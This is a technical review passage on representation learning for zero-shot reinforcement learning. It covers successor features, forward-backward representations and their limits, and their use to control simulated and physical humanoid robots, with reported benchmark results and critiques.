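All the tests used pixel images and five runs per agent. In the ten-by-ten mazes, the goal moved between tasks, and in one maze the gap in the wall moved too. In a three-dimensional environment with four rooms, a green box gave a reward of 1 and a yellow box −1, and the second task swapped these rewards. The agents went through each pair of tasks twice, and the researchers emptied the agents' memory of past steps at every switch. In the robot tests, the agent first learned to make a simulated half-cheetah run forward. The agent then had to make the half-cheetah run backward or faster, or control a different body.

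The baselines were a DQN variant, APS, and successor-feature agents with a reconstruction loss, an orthogonality loss or fixed random features. The reconstruction and orthogonality agents were trained with both of the new losses as well as their own. The comparison with them therefore tests whether an extra constraint helps when rewards already train the features, not whether the older methods work.

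Chua and colleagues present the returns as learning curves, without a table of scores. In the mazes, their agent did at least as well as the baselines and transferred better to later tasks, while the extra losses often slowed learning. In the robot tests, which left out APS, it beat all the baselines. When at least 30 per cent of actions in two of the four rooms were replaced with random ones, the other successor-feature agents failed to learn the second task properly. The advantage was smaller when agents kept their memory between tasks, and in one maze seen from above, the orthogonality agent did slightly better after a slow start.

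The researchers also computed the true SR for the mazes and measured its rank correlation with the learned ψ. These are the results after training in the maze with the moving gap:

| Agent | Partial view | Whole maze visible |
|---|---|---|
| Two losses (Chua and colleagues) | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| With orthogonality loss | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| With reconstruction loss | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Fixed random features | 0.29 | 0.06 |
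| APS | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Two losses plus the TD rule for ψ | 0.34 | 0.26 |

With the partial view, the two-loss agent's correlation was already 0.24 before training, so learning added little. The reconstruction agent's low score with the whole maze visible fits the pixel-counting problem. With the partial view, the agent in the last row had the highest correlation but learned less stably. Chua and colleagues warn that neatly clustered features don't always lead to a good policy. Measures of collapse can detect a failure but don't show that the features are useful.

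Features can also be unstable without collapsing. In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, Chua, Precup and Richards (2026) applied the two-loss method to environments that drift, for example because a robot's mass changes every ten episodes, so both φ and ψ have to keep adapting. Chua et al. stored several copies of ψ's parameters in a chain, where each copy is pulled towards its neighbours and later copies change more slowly. This worked better than using the same kind of chain for action values. Methods that preserve old learning also outperformed methods that reset parts of the network to keep it adaptable.

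### Features for rewards nobody has specified

Features trained on past rewards can leave out what a later reward depends on, just as the water and food features could not express a reward at A. Training without rewards avoids this bias, but then something else has to determine which details of the image to keep.

Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, derived the best features for when the future reward is unknown. He considered three kinds of random task: reaching one random state, collecting random rewards everywhere, and collecting a few randomly scattered rewards. The best features for all three are the reward functions for which the choice of action makes the greatest difference to value, relative to the size of the reward. By this criterion, a cloud moving across the background needs no features if the agent can't affect it, because a reward that depended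 only on the cloud would make all actions equally good, whereas a reconstruction loss would still use capacity to represent the cloud.

Ollivier's result assumes that the agent's policy stays close to a reference policy, and Ollivier gives no algorithm for learning the features. In deterministic environments with γ near 1, the features are the leading eigenvectors of the sum of the reference policy's SR and its time-reversed counterpart. These are related to the Laplacian eigenvectors but generally differ from them.

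### Predicting future features

Several recent methods train an encoder to predict its own future outputs instead of future images. The encoder can then ignore unpredictable noise, because predicting it brings no benefit. An encoder that outputs constant features would again predict perfectly, so the usual precaution is to treat the target as fixed and compute it with a slowly updated copy of the encoder. Jajoo and colleagues found that the features still grew more alike. Adding an orthogonality penalty prevented this, and even a small penalty significantly improved the agents' returns.

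Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues (2025), in *TD-JEPA*, extended the idea from the next step to the whole discounted future. Their method has an encoder f, which describes the present state to the agent, and a separate encoder for φ, which defines the possible rewards. For a robot in a building, f might need joint angles, while φ might need only the layout of the rooms. A predictor ψ takes f(s), an action and a code z for a policy, as in the universal network of Borsa and colleagues. For a recorded step from s to s′, the loss is

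‖ ψ(f(s), a, z) − φ(s′) − γψ(f(s′), a′, z) ‖²

where a′ is the action that policy z would take at s′. This is the TD rule for successor features, counted from the next state. It treats the last two terms as fixed and changes only f and ψ. A mirror-image loss trains φ, with a second predictor that starts from φ(s) and predicts the future outputs of f. Meanwhile, each policy learns to choose actions with a high ψ·z. None of this needs rewards. When a task arrives, the agent fits z so that φ·z matches some sample rewards, and then runs the policy for that z.

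Bagatella and colleagues prove that a simplified version cannot collapse. Let F be a matrix with the row f(s) for each state, T a linear predictor and Y the fixed targets. If T is always the best predictor for the current F, its errors are uncorrelated with the features:

Fᵀ(FT − Y) = 0

A gradient step changes F in the direction −(FT − Y)Tᵀ. The rate of change of FᵀF is therefore −Fᵀ(FT − Y)Tᵀ plus its transpose, and both terms are zero when T is the optimal linear predictor. FᵀF then stays constant, so features that begin distinct cannot all shrink to zero or become identical. A real network's predictor is neither linear nor always optimal, and the full algorithm adds an orthonormality penalty to both encoders, so the experiments don't show that prediction alone prevents collapse. The theorems linking the method to the successor measure also assume that moves between any two states are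 equally likely in both directions, which is rarely true of an agent heading for a goal.

The tests covered 65 tasks, with all methods tuned in a similar way. The control tasks are scored out of 1,000. The goal tasks, which involve mazes and moving objects, are scored by success rate.

| Tasks and input | Laplacian | Forward-backward | Jajoo and colleagues | BYOL-γ | TD-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
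| Control, images | 293 | 456 | 526 | 582 | 629 |
| Control, physical state | 591 | 648 | 610 | 645 | 661 |
| Goals, images | 30.6 | 39.9 | 39.1 | 41.6 | 41.3 |
| Goals, physical state | 14.8 | 39.0 | 27.1 | 30.4 | 38.0 |

TD-JEPA's clearest advantage is on control from images. BYOL-γ, which predicts the future under the behaviour that produced the data rather than under the agent's own policies, matches it on goal tasks from images, where that behaviour is closer to expert play. All the methods did poorly on some tasks, such as arranging two cubes from images, where none succeeded more than 3 per cent of the time. Tuning also matters a great deal, since Jajoo and colleagues' method scored 2.4 times as high from images in these tests as in its original ones. The encoder f was useful beyond the zero-shot tests too, since agents that kept it frozen while training on a single task often learned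 quickly.

### Predictable and irrelevant detail

Training an encoder by prediction favours features that are easy to predict. *AVL-JEPA* (2026) argues that these need not be the features that matter for control, and that penalties against collapse don't solve this problem. For example, a clock in the corner of the image is perfectly predictable and unaffected by any action. An encoder could devote many of its features to the clock and few to the robot's gripper, and still satisfy a penalty that requires varied, uncorrelated outputs. The paper adds a loss that requires the features to retain information about how actions change the state. Its argument concerns models that predict step by step, but TD-JEPA's penalty also depends only on the statistics of the outputs, so the same objection seems to apply to it, at least in part.

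*MotionJEPA* (2026) compares methods on three simple simulated games, each with six to eight true state variables and 192 numbers to encode them. After training, the researchers tried to recover each variable from the features. Only their own method, which emphasises what changes between images, kept the normalised error below 0.1 for every type of variable. The other methods lost information even though 192 numbers were far more than they needed.

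One possible way to avoid these problems is to train the encoder to output the physical state directly. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this, and the error in the predicted state remained high even after training converged. The features did not notably improve generalisation, whereas directing the encoder to the parts of the image that matter for the dynamics did. Because the encoder never learned to predict the state accurately, the experiment is weak evidence about how well the true state would work as features.

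## Forward-backward representations and whether one model can serve every reward

Successor features handle only rewards that are weighted sums of φ, and a designer or a training method has to choose φ before the agent meets its rewards. An agent that predicted its visits to the states themselves would not have this problem, because the return for any reward attached to states is a sum of those visits weighted by the reward. In *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, Touati and Ollivier (2021) proposed the forward-backward (FB) representation as a way to make these predictions in large and continuous environments, for the best policy of every reward at once.

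### The successor measure

In a continuous environment an agent almost never returns to exactly the same point, so the expected number of visits to a single point is usually zero. The successor measure therefore gives a number to each region X of the state space:

M(s, a, X) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr( sₜ is in X | s₀ = s, a₀ = a )

This is the expected discounted time the agent spends in X if it takes action a in s and then follows its policy. If a robot reaches the kitchen after two steps and stays there, then with γ = 0.9 the kitchen's measure is 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1, out of 10 for the whole building. The Bellman equation is the one for the SR with regions in place of states:

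M(s, a, X) = 1(s is in X) + γ E( M(s₁, a₁, X) )

where s₁ is the next state and a₁ the action the policy takes there.

An agent can't learn from this equation point by point, because the first term is almost never 1 as X shrinks to a point. Blier and colleagues describe this as an infinitely sparse reward, and they solve the problem by learning a density m instead. If ρ is the distribution of states in the training data, m(s, a, s′) is the discounted time the agent will spend around s′, divided by the share of ρ that lies there. If the kitchen holds a fifth of the data, the robot's density there averages 8.1/0.2 = 40.5. The value of an action is the average of m(s, a, s′) r(s′) over states s′ drawn from ρ.

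### Two vectors and a code

FB approximates the density by the inner product of two vectors, each with d numbers:

m(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s′)

The forward vector F summarises where the agent goes from s, and the backward vector B describes s′ as a destination. The code z is another list of d numbers, and it selects a policy:

π_z(s) = the action a with the largest F(s, a, z)·z

When a reward r arrives, the agent averages over its data to get

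z = E( r(s)B(s) )

and follows π_z, without planning or further training. If the task is to reach a single goal g, the agent can simply set z = B(g), since the scale of a reward doesn't affect the best policy.

The argument that π_z is optimal takes one line. If the approximation is exact, the value of π_z for the reward r is

Q(s, a) = E( m(s, a, s′) r(s′) ) = F(s, a, z)·E( B(s′) r(s′) ) = F(s, a, z)·z

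The policy picks the action with the largest F·z, which is the policy's own value for that action. A policy that always takes the best action according to its own values is optimal.

At the fork between A and the rewards at B and C, an agent with a forward-backward representation can change its route when the reward moves. Give each state its own dimension, and let B(s) be the one-hot vector for s divided by ρ(s). Then z is the list of rewards, and F(s, a, z) is a row of M under the best policy for those rewards. With the reward at B, the row for going on from A is (1, 0.9, 0, 0.81, 0). When the reward moves to C, z changes, so the row becomes (1, 0.9, 0, 0, 0.81). The agent goes on and turns right, whereas an agent with a single SR took the exit.

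F is also the successor features of B. To see this, multiply both sides of m = F·B by the vector B(s′) and average over the data:

Σₜ γᵗ E( B(sₜ) ) = E( BBᵀ ) F(s, a, z)

During training, a penalty pushes E(BBᵀ) towards the identity matrix, which makes F equal to the expected discounted sum of B along the agent's path. F thus serves as universal successor features, with a learned B in place of the designer's φ. If the designer fixes B in advance, the method reduces to universal successor features, up to a change of variables.

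Learning B matters even when a designer knows which features the reward will depend on. Touati and Ollivier let B take only those features as input, while F still takes the full state. Given enough dimensions, FB can then represent any function of those features, including the earlier preference for a temperature of 20 degrees.

### The training loss

Training needs no rewards. It uses a recorded step from s to s₁ by action a, a random code z, and a state s′ drawn separately from the data:

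L = ½( F(s, a, z)·B(s′) − γF̄(s₁, a₁, z)·B̄(s′) )² − F(s, a, z)·B(s)

Here a₁ is the action π_z takes at s₁, and the bars mark slowly updated copies of the networks, which the gradient treats as fixed. The squared term trains the prediction for a random state s′ to equal γ times the prediction one step later. Vectors of zeros would satisfy this term alone. The last term raises the prediction for the agent's current state, and corresponds to the 1 in the Bellman equation. The agent is always in some state, so every step provides this signal.

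Suppose an agent stays in one state forever and the discount is 0.9. If x is F·B, the gradient of the loss with respect to x is x − 0.9x̄ − 1, which is zero at x = 1 + 0.9x̄. Repeated updates bring x to 10, the correct discounted number of visits. The zero vectors that satisfied the joint TD rule for φ and ψ don't minimise this loss, because any small positive F·B lowers it.

Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, derive the same loss from a regression whose target is the right-hand side of the density's Bellman equation, 1(s′ = s)/ρ(s′) plus γ times the next prediction. Expanding the squared error gives a term with 1/ρ(s′), but a state s′ drawn from ρ equals s with probability ρ(s), so ρ cancels and the agent doesn't have to estimate it.

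In the full algorithm, the agent repeats these steps:

1. It draws a random code and acts on it for an episode, with some random actions, and stores what happens.
2. It draws a batch of stored steps, a separate batch of states s′ and a batch of new codes.
3. It chooses a₁ by a softmax over F̄·z, a smoothed version of taking the best action.
4. It updates F and B with the loss above and the penalty on B.
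5. It moves the slow copies a little towards the current networks.

The agent can reuse one recorded step with any number of codes. Touati and Ollivier state that the method doesn't solve exploration, since an agent acting on random codes may never reach distant states. *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Dual-Value Forward-Backward Representation* therefore adds an exploration bonus.

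Touati and Ollivier tested FB on two mazes, a simulated robot arm and a version of Ms. Pac-Man with 148 goal positions on the screen. The baseline was a DQN that takes the goal as an extra input. On Ms. Pac-Man, the baseline learned nothing until they added hindsight experience replay, which relabels a failed attempt as a successful one to reach wherever the agent ended up. FB's success rate rose with d. At the best d, FB matched the baseline, and on Ms. Pac-Man it also learned faster. Each method had only three runs.

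FB could also handle tasks that cannot be specified to a trained goal-reaching agent. To reach a goal while avoiding certain states, the agent subtracts a multiple of those states' B vectors from the goal's B vector. To reach the nearer of two goals, it adds the two goals' vectors. The evidence is a set of example trajectories that succeed, but no success rates are reported.

### Rewards that the code leaves out

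The optimality argument assumes that F·B equals the density exactly. Touati and Ollivier proved that an exact solution exists in a finite environment if d is at least the number of state-action pairs. Zheng and colleagues proved that d can't be any smaller, because for any policy M is the inverse of I − γP over state-action pairs and so has full rank, while a product of F and B has rank at most d. If rewards depend only on states, one dimension per state is enough. In a continuous environment d would have to be infinite, so no network can represent the density exactly. The experiments below use 50 or 128 dimensions.

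With fewer dimensions, some rewards disappear. Suppose there are three states, equally common in the data, and B codes them as (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The code for the rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃ is

z = ⅓( r₁ + r₃, r₂ + r₃ )

The rewards (−k, −k, k) give z = (0, 0), the same code as no reward at all, however large k is. If the agent can stay in any state, staying in the third is worth 10k with γ = 0.9, but FB predicts 0 for every action. The rewards (1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, 1) also share a code, z = (⅓, 0), so the agent behaves the same way in both tasks, although the best place to stay is the first state in one and the third in the other.

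Zheng and colleagues state the general result as an arbitrarily large error in the predicted optimal value. This is less serious than it sounds, because they make the error large by scaling up the reward, and doubling all rewards doubles the error of any method. Touati and Ollivier's bound also scales with the reward. If F·B is off by at most ε on average over the data, π_z loses at most 3ε/(1 − γ) times the largest reward. They also wrote in 2021 that FB treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero. This is the more serious problem, because the agent ignores such a reward however large it is, and the code gives no warning.

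The number of dimensions a forward-backward representation needs depends on the agent's tasks. Touati and Ollivier give an example in which two are enough to reach any single goal. The agent is on a ring of 12 squares, numbered 0 to 11 like the hours on a clock, and can step either way or stay. B(s) is the point at hour s on a unit circle, F is the point for the square where the action leads, and the code z for a goal is B(goal). For an agent at 3 with the goal at 5, F·z is 0.87 for stepping to 4, 0.5 for staying and 0 for stepping back, so it steps to 4. The same method works for every start and goal. But a reward at both 0 and 6 gets the code (1, 0) + (−1, 0) = (0, 0), so every action scores 0 and the agent has no reason to go to either.

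### Why a blurred reward is often good enough

The argument for low rank is that it discards the least useful details first. F·B approximates I + γP + γ²P² + …, where P is the policy's transition matrix, and the best low-rank approximation keeps the patterns that decay most slowly under P. These are the long-range patterns that eigenoptions use.

On the three-state line from the section on eigenvectors, two dimensions can keep the patterns (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, −1), which have the largest eigenvalues of M, but they lose (1, −2, 1). Now put a reward of 1 at A, which is

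(1, 0, 0) = ⅓(1, 1, 1) + ½(1, 0, −1) + ⅙(1, −2, 1)

Dropping the last part gives values of 4.24, 3.33 and 2.42 for the three states, against true values of 4.36, 3.10 and 2.54. The agent still moves toward A. It would choose badly only if the reward consisted mostly of the dropped pattern, such as a reward that is positive at both ends and negative in the middle.

Touati and Ollivier saw this blurring in their four-room maze. With d = 25, the agent often stopped right next to its goal, which lowered its score because only the exact square counted. With d = 75, the predicted values were much sharper. Smoothness is a reasonable assumption about what people will ask for, such as being in a certain part of a building or moving at a certain speed, but a task that depends on one narrow strip of floor violates it.

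Rank doesn't seem to be the main limit on current benchmarks. Zheng and colleagues varied the dimension d from 25 to 512 in their own variant of FB and found no consistent improvement at higher values. The theorem about missing rewards is correct, but if such rewards were common in these tasks, increasing d should have helped.

### A policy that depends on its own predictions

The other objection would apply even with enough dimensions. TD learning for a fixed policy is a contraction, meaning that updating every entry once shrinks the distance between any two estimates to at most γ times what it was, so repeated updates converge to a single fixed point. This argument doesn't cover FB, where the policy isn't fixed because F determines π_z and π_z determines what F should predict.

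Zheng and colleagues prove that the FB update isn't a contraction. If every F and every B is multiplied by −1, each product F·B stays the same, so the distance between the original and sign-flipped models' predictions is zero. But F·z changes sign, so each policy in the flipped model takes the action that the original rates lowest, and the next update gives the two models different predictions. The update has then turned a distance of zero into a positive one, which a contraction can't do.

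Q-learning is also circular, since its values determine the action that its targets assume. It is still a contraction, because a small change in the values can change their maximum only slightly. FB uses the chosen action to predict visits to every state, and those predictions can change abruptly when the action changes. If the two turns at the fork are nearly tied, a tiny change in F can flip the choice and drop the predicted visits to B from 0.9 to 0.

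This rules out the usual proof of convergence but doesn't prove that FB diverges, and Zheng and colleagues say that whether it converges remains open. FB also has many fixed points. Touati and Ollivier had already noted that rotating F and B and relabelling the codes to match leaves every policy unchanged.

Zheng and colleagues tested FB in an environment with three states and three actions. From the start state, one action keeps the agent there and the other two lead to different states that it can't leave. They used nine dimensions, one per state-action pair, so rank could not be the cause of a failure. They also trained on exact densities, calculated by inverting a matrix, so errors in TD targets could not be the cause either. After 100,000 training steps, FB's squared error in the successor ratio, their name for the density, was still about 0.04. The error persisted with other learning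 rates, softmax temperatures and network designs, and in a second environment with five states in a ring.

An error of 0.04 is small per entry. It is the sum of the squared errors of 81 entries, so a typical entry is off by about 0.02, while the entries average 1 because the paper's successor measure includes a factor of 1 − γ. But the error stopped shrinking, and it should have kept shrinking if the algorithm was approaching an exact solution. The cause could be instability or a hard fitting problem, because small networks with layers of 32 units had to produce a different nine-by-nine matrix for every possible code.

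### One-step FB

Zheng and colleagues remove the circularity by learning the successor measure of a single policy, the one that produced the data. In their method, one-step FB, F no longer takes z as input, and the next action a₁ in the loss comes from the data instead of from π_z. The agent still computes z = E(r(s)B(s)) for a new reward and takes the action with the largest F(s, a)·z. Blier and colleagues had studied F and B for a fixed policy, and one-step FB adds a policy for each code z.

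In the three-state environment, one-step FB's errors fell below 10⁻⁷ within 40,000 steps. However, it had only one fixed matrix to fit, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods target different solutions.

However, one-step FB no longer guarantees the best policy. F·z is the value of taking one action and then following the policy that generated the data, so the agent improves on that policy by only one step. In the fork example, if the data came from an agent that turned at random, one-step FB would wrongly exit at A, as an agent with a random-policy SR does. The rank limit also remains, since B still compresses the reward into d numbers.

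Zheng and colleagues then compared the two methods on 46 tasks in ten domains, with eight runs per method, or four where the input was images. The agents trained on recorded data without rewards and received each task's rewards only afterwards. The walking robots' scores are out of 1,000, the arm's are out of 250, and the others are success rates in per cent. The last column shows the best of five other methods, including ICVF, which predicts the visits of agents heading for various goals, and HILP, which learns features whose distances reflect travel time.

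| Domain | FB | One-step FB | Ratio | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 400 | 379 | 0.95 | 619 |
| Half-cheetah | 271 | 378 | 1.39 | 187 |
| Four-legged robot | 246 | 645 | 2.62 | 546 |
| Robot arm, reaching | 10 | 22 | 2.20 | 23 |
| Ant robot, large maze | 25 | 30 | 1.20 | 34 |
| Ant robot, maze with teleports | 16 | 11 | 0.69 | 29 |
| Moving one cube | 2 | 3 | 1.50 | 30 |
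| Drawer, window and cube | 6 | 8 | 1.33 | 19 |
| Moving one cube, images | 12 | 14 | 1.17 | 13 |
| Drawer, window and cube, images | 13 | 16 | 1.23 | 11 |

The abstract gives the average improvement over FB as 24 per cent, while the results section gives it as 1.4 times. The second figure matches the mean of the ten ratios, 1.43. Zheng and colleagues don't explain how they calculated the first. The mean depends heavily on the four-legged robot and the arm, and a rise in success from 2 to 3 per cent counts as a 50 per cent gain. The median ratio is 1.28, which is closer to the abstract's figure and a better guide to a typical domain. Several of the differences, including FB's lead on the walker, are within the variation between runs.

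One-step FB clearly performs best on the four-legged robot and probably on the half-cheetah. Both FB methods do poorly on the goal tasks with physical state as input, where HILP and ICVF do better. Zheng and colleagues suspect that a reward that only marks the goal reduces the code to a single B vector, whereas HILP and ICVF learn directly about reaching goals.

The size of the gains in the table also depends on how strong the FB baseline is. FB averaged 648 on control tasks from physical state in the TD-JEPA tests from the previous section, but it averages 306 over the three walking robots here. The gap between these two implementations is as large as most of the gains in the table, though the tasks and data may differ, and Zheng and colleagues reimplemented every method because earlier papers had reported inconsistent results. The safest conclusion is that a method without FB's optimality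 guarantee can perform about as well as FB or better, which suggests that FB as currently trained benefits little from the guarantee.

A one-step policy can also be a good starting point for further training. On two tasks, agents that began with one-step FB's policy and then learned from rewards needed considerably less experience than agents that began with FB's policy, and less than half as much as agents that started from scratch.

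### Better codes for the same model

The pretrained model may contain a good policy for a task, but errors in F and B can make the formula z = E(r(s)B(s)) pick a different one. Instead of retraining the networks, *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) searches for a better code z.

Their search relies on a quantity that FB already contains. Let W(z) be the average of F(s₀, a₀, z) over starting states and the actions π_z takes there. The share of its time that π_z spends around s, divided by that state's share of the data, is then approximately

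w(s) = (1 − γ) W(z)·B(s)

The agent can now estimate how well any π_z would do, without running it, by averaging the recorded rewards with these weights. It starts from the usual code and adjusts z to increase this estimate. Penalties keep the weights from becoming very uneven and z from moving far from its starting point, so the search avoids policies that look good only because the data contains little information about them. Asadulaev and colleagues report consistent gains over existing methods on locomotion, goal and motion-imitation tasks.

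The search can't recover a reward that B misses, though. Ignoring the steps that keep the weights positive and bounded, the weighted average of the rewards is

E( w(s) r(s) ) = (1 − γ) W(z)·E( B(s) r(s) )

The search uses the reward only through the reward's original code, so it is close to generalised policy improvement over codes, which Touati and Ollivier had suggested for codes unlike those in training. If the original code is zero, every policy gets the same estimate. With perfect F and B, the search would return the original code.

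Asadulaev and colleagues also describe ReLA, a 2025 method that does address the missing part. ReLA splits the reward into a part the features can express and a remainder. It keeps the pretrained prediction for the first part and trains a new value network on the remainder, which requires new interaction with the environment. For the rewards (−k, −k, k) above, the remainder is the entire reward, so the agent would learn the task's values from scratch.

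### Models that store something else

Whether such repairs still count as zero-shot depends on the definition. Di Ventura and colleagues propose a strict standard, instant extraction, under which the work of finding a policy for a new reward shouldn't grow with the number of behaviours the model contains. Computing one average for z meets this standard, but searching over codes may not. Even so, they see no obvious point at which a modest search stops being zero-shot.

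Direct methods learn the best values for each reward, taking a description of the reward as input, instead of predicting visits. Functional Reward Encoding, for example, uses a transformer to compress a sample of states and their rewards into a code. It trains on a mixture of goal rewards, linear rewards and random networks. Such a method does not have the blind spots of FB's linear code, but it relies on new rewards resembling the ones in its training mixture.

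Proto successor measures, which Agarwal, Sikchi and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead describe all possible behaviours at once. This works because the equations linking visits to transitions are linear. From A in the fork example, an agent can exit, go on and turn left, or go on and turn right, and the visits of any policy are a mixture of the visits under these three. If it exits half the time and otherwise turns left or right equally often, its discounted visits are 0.45 to X and 0.2025 each to B and C. The model learns a set of basis functions that can be combined in this way. They don't depend on any policy, so F's circularity doesn't arise. For each new reward, the agent must solve a small optimisation problem to find the mixture with the highest value in which no state has a negative number of visits. With too few basis functions, the model leaves out some behaviours.

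Other models learn to generate future states instead of scoring them. Janner, Mordatch and Levine introduced one kind, gamma-models, in 2020. Given a state and an action, a gamma-model samples a future state in proportion to the policy's discounted visits. It trains partly on its own samples. With probability 1 − γ the target is the current state, and otherwise it is a sample from the model at the next step. To value an action, the agent averages the reward over many samples and divides by 1 − γ, so with γ = 0.9 an average of 0.4 means a value of 4. Because the agent applies the reward to whole states, it can in principle evaluate any reward. But if only one sampled state in a thousand has a reward, the agent needs many thousands of samples to compare two actions. Like one-step FB, the basic version describes only one policy.

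## Controlling simulated and real bodies without task training

Touati and Ollivier first tested forward-backward (FB) representations on goal-reaching tasks with a few discrete actions. Controlling a body is harder because every joint takes a continuous command and most ways of moving them end in a fall. In *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023) measured how closely a model trained without rewards can match an agent trained on each task.

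The benchmark had 13 tasks. One was reaching goals in a maze, and the others were four tasks each, such as standing and running, for a two-legged walker, a half-cheetah and a four-legged robot. The training data were recordings of three agents that had explored without task rewards, each with a different method. For a new task, the model calculated the task's code z from 10,000 states with their rewards or, in the maze, from the goal alone. The baseline was TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, trained on the same recordings with the task's rewards added. Averaged over all tasks and recordings, with ten runs each, FB reached 81 per cent of TD3's score.

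The best of ten methods based on successor features used Laplacian eigenvectors and reached 74 per cent. All the methods that learned their features with an encoder failed in the maze. Touati and colleagues think the two coordinates already described the state well, so the encoders could not improve on them. But a weighted sum of coordinates increases steadily across the maze, so it can direct the agent to an edge and not to a goal in the middle.

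The 81 per cent is relative to TD3 using the same data, so it doesn't reflect how good the data were. With one of the three sets of recordings, TD3 did badly on every four-legged task, so a method could match it there and still barely get the body to walk.

### Rewards, poses and motions as codes

*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) extended FB to a simulated human figure with a model called Meta Motivo. *BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) then adapted the method to a physical humanoid robot. Each model converts a user's reward, pose or motion into a code for its policy network. As before, the code for a reward is the average of r(s)B(s) over stored states, and the code for a pose g is B(g). The code for a motion is the average of B over its frames.

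The rule for motions follows from the one for rewards. If the reward r(s) is the frequency of state s in the motion divided by its frequency in the training data, then averaging r(s)B(s) over the data gives the average of B over the motion.

A single code for a whole motion cannot make an agent follow that motion in time. On the ring of 12 squares from the previous section, where B(s) is the point at hour s on a unit circle, a motion through 2, 3 and 4 gives a code that points to 3, so the agent goes to 3 and stays there. A full lap gives (0, 0), which points to no square. BFM-Zero therefore computes a new code at every step from the next few frames. An agent at 2 that has to pass through 3, 4 and 5 gets a code that points to 4, so it steps forward.

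### What motion recordings add

Plain FB with a limited number of dimensions cannot learn every possible policy, and little in its training favours the useful ones. Tirinzoni and colleagues found that it tends to collapse to a few policies that do badly on the tasks people care about. They therefore steer it towards human movement using motion capture, which records body positions but not the joint commands that produced them.

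They train a second network, the discriminator, to tell recorded motions from the agent's own behaviour. It sees a state s and a code z, and outputs D(s, z), the probability that the state comes from a recorded motion with that code. The agent then earns

log( D / (1 − D) )

which is 1.39 when D is 0.8, zero when the discriminator can't decide, and −1.39 when D is 0.2. A separate network Q learns the long-run value of these rewards, and the policy chooses actions that maximise

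F(s, a, z)·z + αQ(s, a, z)

where α sets how strongly human movement counts. The discriminator needs to see the code because otherwise the agent could satisfy it by looking human in general, without matching any particular motion. When the researchers removed the code from its input, motion tracking got worse while scores on reward tasks stayed about the same. Removing the F·z term hurt both, so FB contributes more than a way of encoding motions.

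The agent trained on 8,902 motions totalling about 29 hours, and practised for 30 million steps, or about eleven and a half days of simulated time. The tests used 45 rewards, 50 poses and 990 motions that the researchers had held back. The table compares Meta Motivo with ASE, an earlier method that also uses motion data and needs no task training, and with agents trained separately on each task (TD3 for rewards and poses, and the tracking method PHC for motions).

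| Test | ASE | Meta Motivo | Larger Meta Motivo | Trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average return, rewards | 105.7 | 151.7 | 179.9 | 249.7 |
| Poses reached | 22% | 48% | 66% | 98% |
| Held-back motions tracked | 40% | 83% | 84% | 94% |

Tirinzoni and colleagues report that the smaller model achieves 73.4 per cent of the task-trained agents' performance. That figure is the mean of seven scores, four of which measure tracking, Meta Motivo's best category. Weighting rewards, poses and tracking equally gives 68 per cent. The larger model, which has 288 million parameters instead of 25 million, improves mostly on rewards and poses.

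Fifty people also watched clips of Meta Motivo and TD3 doing the same tasks. On the reward tasks, they judged the two about equally successful, although TD3 earned far more reward. They found Meta Motivo more human-like in 83 per cent of cases and TD3 in 4 per cent. On the pose tasks, they preferred Meta Motivo's movement in 69 per cent of cases and TD3's in 6 per cent, although TD3 reached more of the poses. A reward for moving forward doesn't specify how to move. Meta Motivo learns that from the motion data, and the return doesn't measure it.

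The motion data also limit the model. It performs poorly on tasks unlike the recorded motions, such as moving along the ground, and sometimes falls or stands up unnaturally. An agent that plans with the exact simulator earned about 18 per cent more reward than Meta Motivo, but it needed at least 30 minutes for a ten-second episode. Meta Motivo took 12 seconds to compute a code and act.

### From simulation to a physical robot

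Li and colleagues trained BFM-Zero in simulation for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, using 40 motions of several minutes each. A real robot can't measure everything available in simulation, such as the velocity of each body part. The policy therefore receives only current and recent readings from the robot's sensors and recent commands, while F, B and the other value networks receive the full simulated state. During training, the researchers varied masses, friction and joint offsets, pushed the robot and added sensor noise. They also penalised behaviour that could damage it, such as driving a joint to its limit.

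These changes reduced performance in simulation. Compared with an idealised version that saw the full state and trained without the variations, BFM-Zero had 2.5 per cent more error in tracking and 10.7 per cent more in reaching poses, and earned 25.9 per cent less on reward tasks. These percentages aren't comparable with Meta Motivo's, because they compare two versions of one method rather than a method with agents trained on each task. Moving BFM-Zero to a second simulator changed its scores by less than 7 per cent.

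Performance fell most on reward tasks, partly because the code depends on which stored states the agent averages. When the reward was for standing still, a few random samples of states gave codes that performed very badly. Li and colleagues suspect that the varied physics makes the stored data more random, so a small sample is less reliable.

On the physical robot, one model followed dances, fighting moves and walking styles, moved between poses without a planned path, and responded to rewards for speed, wrist height and crouching. Adding two rewards together made it walk backwards with its arms raised. It kept its balance when someone kicked or shoved it, and when someone dragged it to the ground, it stood up and returned to its pose. These trials show that the behaviour transfers to hardware, but Li and colleagues present them as qualitative checks on selected tasks and report no success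 rates.

### What the data leave out

An FB model can't plan through places missing from its training data. If every recorded walk in the fork example had turned left, C would never appear in the data, so a reward at C would add nothing to the average r(s)B(s), and the forward representation F would not have learned where the right turn leads.

A neural network makes this worse because it still produces a prediction for the missing turn, and the policy picks whichever action has the highest prediction. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) shows that FB overestimates the value of actions missing from its data, and that its predicted values rise as the data become fewer and less varied, while the actual returns are low. In one test, Jeen removed every leftward move from a maze's recordings and asked for policies to reach two goals. Plain FB reached neither after a million training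 steps, but a version that penalises high predicted values for unrecorded actions reached both.

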